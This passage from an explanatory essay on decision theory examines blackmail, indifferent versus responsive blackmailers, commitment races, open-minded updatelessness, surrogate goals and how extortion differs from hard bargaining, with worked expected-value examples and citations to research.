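Bentham's Bulldog also says that no academic decision theorist accepts FDT. According to a correction to the post, that includes Ben Levinstein, who wrote *Cheating Death in Damascus* with Soares. If this is right, it is some evidence against the theory. The evidence is weaker if most of these philosophers use "rational" for acts judged after updating, because then they and FDT's supporters are partly answering different questions.

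Replacing "rational" with two terms would help only partly. Everyone might agree to call refusing "policy-rational" and paying "act-rational", but the victim would still have to decide whether to send the money.

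## What if the blackmailer does not care how the victim will respond?

A disposition to refuse protects a victim only from blackmailers who take her likely response into account. Others would make the threat anyway, perhaps because they are vindictive or because they send the same letter to everyone without predicting who will pay. In mechanical blackmail, refusing one of these blackmailers costs the victim $1,000,000 and deters nobody.

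### How many such blackmailers does it take?

Call a blackmailer *responsive* if she threatens only people she expects to pay, and *indifferent* if she threatens people whatever they would do. Suppose the victim has one potential blackmailer, who is indifferent with probability q, and that responsive blackmailers predict perfectly. A victim who would pay gets a letter from either kind and loses the amount demanded, c. A victim who would refuse gets a letter only from the indifferent kind, and then suffers the threatened damage, D. Her expected loss is q × D, so refusing is the better policy if

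q < c/D.

That limit is 0.1% in mechanical blackmail and two thirds for the trading agent. *Factors of extortion scenarios*, an essay on the conditions that make threats possible, gives an example where it falls in between. Alice and Bob each own $10,000, and Alice can pay $500 to press a button that destroys all of Bob's money. She threatens to press it unless he sends her $1,000. Bob should be a refuser if fewer than 10% of the people who might threaten him this way are indifferent to how he will respond.

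The limit on the blackmailer's error rate was also c/D, and this limit applies to mistakes and indifference combined. If responsive blackmailers mistakenly threaten a fraction e of refusers, a refuser's chance of getting a letter is q + (1 − q) × e. In mechanical blackmail with an error rate of 0.05%, the share of indifferent blackmailers must therefore also be below about 0.05%.

A refuser can't estimate q from the blackmail letters she receives, because q is a share of everyone who might have threatened her. The blackmailers she has deterred never write, so all her letters come from people who don't care how she will respond or are wrong about it. Those letters alone make refusing look useless.

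This also makes refusing harder to defend once a letter has come. Even a responsive blackmailer's mistaken prediction depends on the victim's decision function, while an indifferent blackmailer's letter doesn't depend on it at all. If the victim knew beforehand that her blackmailer was indifferent, FDT would recommend paying, for the same reason as CDT. But if she initially thought there was only a 0.05% chance of this, and responsive blackmailers never make mistakes, refusing would cost her $500 on average and paying would cost $1,000. An updateless agent choosing between these two policies would therefore refuse. When a letter arrives, she can infer that the sender is indifferent, but she still refuses because that policy deters responsive blackmailers, even though she knows she isn't facing one. She makes the same kind of sacrifice as an agent who pays in counterfactual mugging.

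She can do better if she can reliably tell the two kinds of blackmailer apart. Paying only those who are visibly indifferent would cost her 50 cents on average. UDT recommends this policy, so an updateless agent may well pay some blackmailers.

### Becoming indifferent

If Bob pays blackmailers who visibly don't care how he will respond, he gives other blackmailers a reason to become indifferent too. If Alice knows his policy, she can build a machine that presses the button unless the money arrives, show it to him, and gain $1,000. If every blackmailer who cares about his response does the same, Bob loses as much as someone who always pays.

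If she built the machine because she expected Bob to pay people who have one, she was still responding to a prediction, and he could have deterred her by being someone who refuses such people. A commenter on Armstrong's story about the baron and the countess similarly proposed that the countess should pay only blackmailers who would have threatened even someone committed to refusing, and only if nobody deliberately made them that way.

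The rule requires the victim to know the blackmailer's history, which the blackmailer has good reason to hide. Suppose Bob can't tell who built a machine for profit and who would have had one regardless. If he pays, he loses $1,000 to each person in either group. If he refuses, only the second group threatens him, and each of them costs him $10,000. He should therefore refuse if the second group makes up less than 10% of the two groups combined, which is again c/D. So q should include only people who would threaten him whatever his policy was, even if many others look the same.

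It isn't obvious how common indifferent blackmailers are. A blackmailer who only wants money can ignore predictions about individual victims, but she is then betting that enough victims will pay. Alice would profit from threatening people at random if more than a third of them paid. In mechanical blackmail, more than 99.9% would have to pay, so greedy people have little reason to be indifferent. Spiteful people may still make threats, and the victim can tolerate only one indifferent blackmailer in a thousand.

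### Commitment races

Bob can also bind himself to refuse. The outcome then depends on who knew about whose commitment.

| | Bob hasn't bound himself | Bob has bound himself to refuse |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice hasn't bound herself** | No threat, nobody loses anything | No threat, nobody loses anything |
| **Alice has bound herself to press unless he pays** | Alice gains $1,000, Bob loses $1,000 | Alice loses $500, Bob loses $10,000 |

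Alice leaves Bob alone if she learns that he has committed himself, but Bob pays if he learns that she committed first, so each wants to be the first to commit.

Now suppose that neither knows what the other has done. Alice gains on average by binding herself if she thinks there is less than a two-thirds chance that Bob is already bound. Bob expects her to threaten him eventually if he does nothing, which would cost him $1,000. He does better by binding himself if he thinks there is less than a 10% chance that she is already bound. If Alice's estimate is 50% and Bob's is 5%, both reasonably bind themselves, and Bob loses everything he owns.

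Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, describes this as a trap for "consequentialists", his term for agents who choose entirely by the expected consequences of their actions. They don't care whether someone's past bad behavior created their current options, so they give in to credible threats, and they make threats when they expect others to give in. They also want to commit early, before they have had much time to think. An agent commits "first" if the other agent treats its commitment as given, even if the other acted earlier by the clock. An agent can come to treat the other's commitment as given just by thinking about what the other will do.

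Even agents who only want to resist bullies can end up fighting each other. In Kokotajlo's example, two AI systems each resolve early on to punish bullying, but they define it differently. One counts it as bullying to demand more than the Nash bargaining solution, which maximizes the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could hope for. Suppose Ann and Ben have $100 to divide, and Ben has no use for more than $50. The Nash solution gives them $50 each. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives Ann about $67 and Ben about $33, which is two thirds of the most each could use. If Ann insists on her $67 and Ben on his $50, they can't agree, although both would rather accept either division than fight.

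*Sender-Receiver Games with Payment Commitments* (2026) shows that letting both sides commit can do harm even when neither guesses wrong. In the games it studies, players can promise beforehand to pay each other, or to destroy some of their own money, depending on what happens. In one example, total welfare is 6 in every equilibrium without commitments. When both players commit simultaneously, there is an equilibrium with lower welfare, because each player's fixed promise makes it unattractive for the other to change hers. If the sender commits first, the guarantee from the case where only she can commit applies again. But in another of the paper's examples, taking turns doesn't restore efficiency.

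One objection to Kokotajlo is that a commitment has no effect on someone who doesn't see it. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head toward each other, and each hopes the other will swerve. A driver can throw her steering wheel out of the window to show that she won't swerve, but this doesn't work if the other driver is blindfolded. Kokotajlo replied that the drivers could still crash if each wrongly guessed what the other would do. Similarly, a blackmailer who makes herself unable to see whether the victim is a refuser has made herself indifferent to how the victim will respond.

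### Does not updating end the race?

An updateless agent acts as if it had made every useful commitment at the start. Martín Soto argued in 2024 that this moves the problem of racing to commit into the agent's prior rather than solving it. If the prior makes it likely that opponents will give way, the agent's best policy is to be aggressive, and two such agents will end up in conflict. If Alice's 50% and Bob's 5% were the priors of two updateless agents, those agents would do just as badly as two people racing to commit.

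They might avoid this by learning more about each other before choosing a policy. But if Bob's response depends on what he learns about Alice, she has a reason to commit herself and let him find out. Soto concludes that agents face a trade-off, because information helps them choose well but using it lets other agents influence what they do. He compares extreme updatelessness to betting everything on one's prior, which turns out very well in some worlds and disastrously in others.

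Game theorists have studied a version of this trade-off without reference to UDT. *Value of information in noncooperative games* (Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues, 2014) notes that when moving first is an advantage, the second player is worse off for seeing the first player's move. A victim who reads the letter and then chooses her best response is in the second player's position. The paper also proves that, generically, every game can have negative marginal value of information unless there are restrictions on how the game may change.

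Soto extends the point to mathematics. If the predictor in counterfactual mugging uses the trillionth digit of pi instead of a coin, an agent that works out the digit beforehand and acts on it loses the benefit of having a policy for both cases. But the agent may need mathematics for everything else it does, including predicting other agents. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) lists extortion and "logical updatelessness", which concerns agents who are uncertain about mathematics, among the open problems in decision theory.

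Yudkowsky argues that an updateless agent need not fear information. After learning a fact, it can still act as its past self would have wanted, even if another action would be better in the world it turned out to be in. Soto accepts that a well-designed updateless agent can look at everything, because it decides in advance which information may affect its actions. But the agent makes that decision using its prior, and can get it wrong.

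Suppose Bob thinks that 5% of potential blackmailers are indifferent. Refusing everyone costs him $500 on average. If he instead pays anyone who seems from the evidence to be indifferent, his average cost is only $50 if the evidence is genuine, but $1,000 if responsive blackmailers can forge it. He should therefore use the evidence if he thinks the chance that they can forge it is below about 47%. He can examine the evidence as closely as he likes when the time comes, but he must decide how far to trust it without relying on anything a forger could supply.

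### Paying some of the time

Yudkowsky doubts that sensible agents would get into commitment races. His example is the ultimatum game, in which two players can share $10 if they agree on a division and otherwise get nothing. He considers $5 each fair. If the other player insists on $6, Yudkowsky would accept with a probability slightly below 5/6, so the other player would get slightly less than $5 on average. Committing to a greedy demand then gains that player nothing, but the two still usually agree.

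The same method also changes the result in the blackmail cases. Alice gains from threatening Bob only if he pays more than a third of the time. If he pays slightly less often than that, he still deters her, and an indifferent blackmailer costs him about $7,000 on average instead of $10,000. This policy is better than always paying if q is below about 14%, whereas outright refusal is better than always paying only if q is below 10%.

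| Case | Outright refusal beats always paying if q is below | Highest chance of payment that still deters | Paying at just under that rate beats always paying if q is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical blackmail | 0.1% | About 99.9% | About 50% |
| Alice's button | 10% | About 33% | About 14% |
| Trading agent | About 67% | 60% | About 83% |

In mechanical blackmail, a victim who pays 99.9% of the time loses only about $2,000 on average when an indifferent blackmailer threatens her. On these assumptions, she should nearly always pay, and her small chance of refusing is enough to deter the blackmailers who do care how she will respond.

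The assumptions are demanding, though. The blackmailer must know how likely the victim is to pay, care only about her average winnings, and be unable to foresee what the victim will do on this occasion. In the standard case she predicts the act itself, so she would write only when the victim was going to pay. The victim also has to know what exposure would cost the blackmailer. If it would cost her $500,000 instead of $1,000,000, a victim who pays 99.9% of the time deters nobody and loses about $2,000 on average to each blackmailer.

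Wei Dai said he didn't know how to turn Yudkowsky's reasoning about the ultimatum game into a general decision theory. Yudkowsky agreed there was a structural problem he couldn't solve, and said he had only been describing what a solution should look like. The method also requires a view about what is fair, which is what Ann and Ben disagreed about.

### Changing the prior without updating

So far, the victim has known that indifferent blackmailers exist but not how common they are. In *Open-minded updatelessness*, Macé, Clifton and Kollin consider an agent who has never thought of the possibility. They use a game of Chicken in which the other driver is a perfect predictor. A normal predictor drives straight on if he expects the agent to swerve, and swerves otherwise. A "crazy" predictor always drives straight on. The agent loses 1 by swerving and 10 by crashing, so an updateless agent who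 knows about both types should plan to swerve only if the probability of a crazy predictor is above 1/10, which is again c/D.

Now suppose the agent has only thought of normal predictors. She plans never to swerve and expects them to get out of her way. When the other driver keeps coming, it occurs to her that he might be crazy. A *closed-minded* updateless agent ignores the new idea and sticks to her plan. An *open-minded* one asks what probability she should have given to crazy predictors at the start, had she thought of them, and then follows the best policy under that revised prior.

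This isn't the same as updating. The open-minded agent had planned not to swerve, so the fact that the other driver hasn't swerved is overwhelming evidence that he is crazy. She ignores that evidence. She drives straight on if she decides that she should originally have given crazy predictors a probability of 5%, and swerves if she decides on 50%.

But a normal predictor can exploit this. If he foresees that she will settle on more than 10%, he can deliberately drive straight, so that she thinks of crazy predictors and swerves. Macé and colleagues show that an agent can't always both follow the policy that is best under her revised prior and be safe from this sort of exploitation. They would give up the safety. A closed-minded agent can't be exploited this way, but she crashes into every crazy predictor she meets.

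The same could happen to a victim of blackmail. If she has never considered indifferent blackmailers, a letter may make her think of them, and a responsive blackmailer could send one for that purpose. She then needs to know what probability she should have given them. Under reverse Bayesianism, one popular rule for such situations, she should keep the ratios between the probabilities of things she had already thought of, but the rule doesn't determine how much probability to give the new possibility. Macé and colleagues mention principles for choosing a prior, such as giving more weight to simpler hypotheses, but leave the choice open.

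Demski has defended open-minded updatelessness with a variant of counterfactual mugging. The predictor comes back a week later and asks for another $100 for the same coin toss. The agent's prior still gives each side of the coin a 50% chance, so her calculation comes out the same and she pays again. LessWrong's encyclopedia entry *Open-Minded Updatelessness*, which Demski edited in May 2026, says that UDT "in some senses, does not learn". The open-minded version is supposed to allow some changes in the agent's probabilities without full updating. Which changes it should allow is still in dispute.

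### Making conflict less harmful

Other researchers have looked for ways to avoid clashes between commitments or make them less damaging. One way is to make commitments conditional on what the other side commits to. According to *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025), this can make cooperation stable in the prisoner's dilemma, but it requires agents to reveal their commitments or even their source code, which may be impractical.

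If agents can read each other's code, they may also be able to renegotiate when their commitments clash. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024) find that agents whose programs renegotiate this way can guarantee themselves a minimum payoff without first agreeing on a particular safe Pareto improvement. A safe Pareto improvement is a change in how everyone plays that is certain to leave them all better off than they would otherwise have been.

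Renegotiation could make threats more common if it were applied carelessly to blackmail. If Alice and Bob had a way to avoid the worst outcome, so that a failed threat did her no harm, she would gain by threatening him however unlikely he was to pay. Bob can avoid this problem with a *surrogate goal*, which means he arranges to care about something harmless, such as whether Alice burns a certain sum of her own money, as much as he cares about what she could really do to him. She then has as much reason to threaten that instead, and if she carries out the threat, he suffers no real harm. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) tries this with language models. Its prompts instruct a model to rewrite a threat, in one case against a publishing house, as a threat to burn money. The new threat must be as bad for the threatener as the old one, and the model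 must not change how credible it is.

Surrogate goals are particularly useful against indifferent blackmailers, because they reduce the harm from threats that refusal can't prevent. But the blackmailer has to accept the substitution, and one who wants to see Bob suffer would have no reason to.

A general solution to commitment races still seems distant. In April 2025, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* argued that an agent could avoid being influenced if it did not simulate its opponent until it had committed itself. Within days, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw. He now claims only that his proposal would keep a small overlap between two sides' demands from leading to disaster.

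### Threats and hard bargains

An agent who compares policies by expected value doesn't need a definition of blackmail. But people can't do that calculation for every demand they receive, and "never give in to blackmail" is useful only to someone who can tell blackmail from a hard bargain. A shopkeeper who won't sell for less than $10 is also threatening to do something the customer would dislike unless she pays.

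Armstrong tries to draw the line in *Extortion and trade negotiations* by comparing each outcome with a default, which is what happens if nobody makes a threat. A situation counts as extortion if it meets these conditions:

- The blackmailer does best if the victim surrenders.
- The victim does worse by surrendering than she would under the default.
- Carrying out the threat is worse for the blackmailer than backing down, and worse than the default.
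- Carrying out the threat is worse for the victim than the default.

Alice's threat to Bob meets all of these conditions, but the shopkeeper's offer does not, because a customer who refuses it keeps her money, as she would have if he had never made it.

The definition depends on the choice of default, which people often disagree about. During the Cuban missile crisis, Armstrong says, the Americans took the default to be a Cuba without nuclear missiles. The Soviets took it to be that countries could put missiles on their allies' territory, as the Americans had in Turkey. He also describes a photographer who sells an adulterous couple the pictures he took of them. This looks like blackmail, but if the couple happened to walk into his shot, he could say he was charging a fee to suppress a picture he had a right to publish.

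Payoffs alone can't settle such disputes. Suppose Carl has spare water that would cost him $500 to get rid of, and Dana's crops, worth $10,000, will die without it. He asks for $1,000. If the default is that he gives her the water, she loses $1,000 by paying and $10,000 by refusing, while he gains $1,000 if she pays and loses $500 if she refuses. These payoffs match Bob and Alice's, and by Armstrong's conditions this is extortion. If the default is that they never met, paying makes her $9,000 better off, and the deal is an ordinary sale.

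Armstrong thinks having a known default matters more than having exactly the right one, since people can adjust their behavior once they know what it is. But the default can greatly benefit the side it favors. *Commitment, Conflict, and Status Quo in Bargaining* (2025) studies repeated bargaining in which the players can commit to demands. If they are patient and lose little by committing, there is an equilibrium in which a player whom the status quo favors strongly enough gets almost everything. Each side therefore has good reason to argue about what the default is.

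Vladimir Nesov raised a deeper objection. Once someone has made a threat, the default is no longer possible, so it isn't clear why it should affect the victim's decision. He suggested that "blackmail" may just be what people call a demand when they have already concluded, by some process they don't understand, that they shouldn't give in. In that case, the difficult part is deciding which demands count as blackmail, and the advice not to give in to blackmail doesn't help with that.

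One response is to define the default as what the other person would do if he thought the victim didn't respond to incentives. Suppose someone offers to save a drowning child for $1,000. If he would have saved the child anyway, he is extorting money, but if he would have walked away, he is selling a service. This definition doesn't depend on norms. However, the commenter who suggested it noticed that it also gives people a reason to become callous, so that their threats will count as offers. Alice gained the same advantage by becoming indifferent.

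A commenter on Armstrong's post proposed a test closer to UDT. A demand is extortion if the target would be better off being known as unwilling to respond to it, and trade if she would be better off being known as willing. The test doesn't require choosing a default, but its answer depends on who else might make the demand. If 5% of the people who might threaten Bob don't care how he will respond, Alice's demand is extortion, because he does better as a known refuser than as a known payer. If 20% don't care, he does better as a known payer, so the same demand is trade.

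Under the same test, it can also be right to turn down an offer that would benefit the recipient. Suppose someone in the ultimatum game offers Bob $1 and keeps $9. Nobody is threatening to make him worse off than before. But if responsive players would offer him $5 once they knew he rejected anything less, while indifferent ones would still offer $1, rejecting low offers gets him $5 × (1 − q) on average and accepting them gets him $1. He should reject the dollar if q is below 80%. He can be much firmer here than with Alice's button, because refusing an indifferent player costs him only $1.
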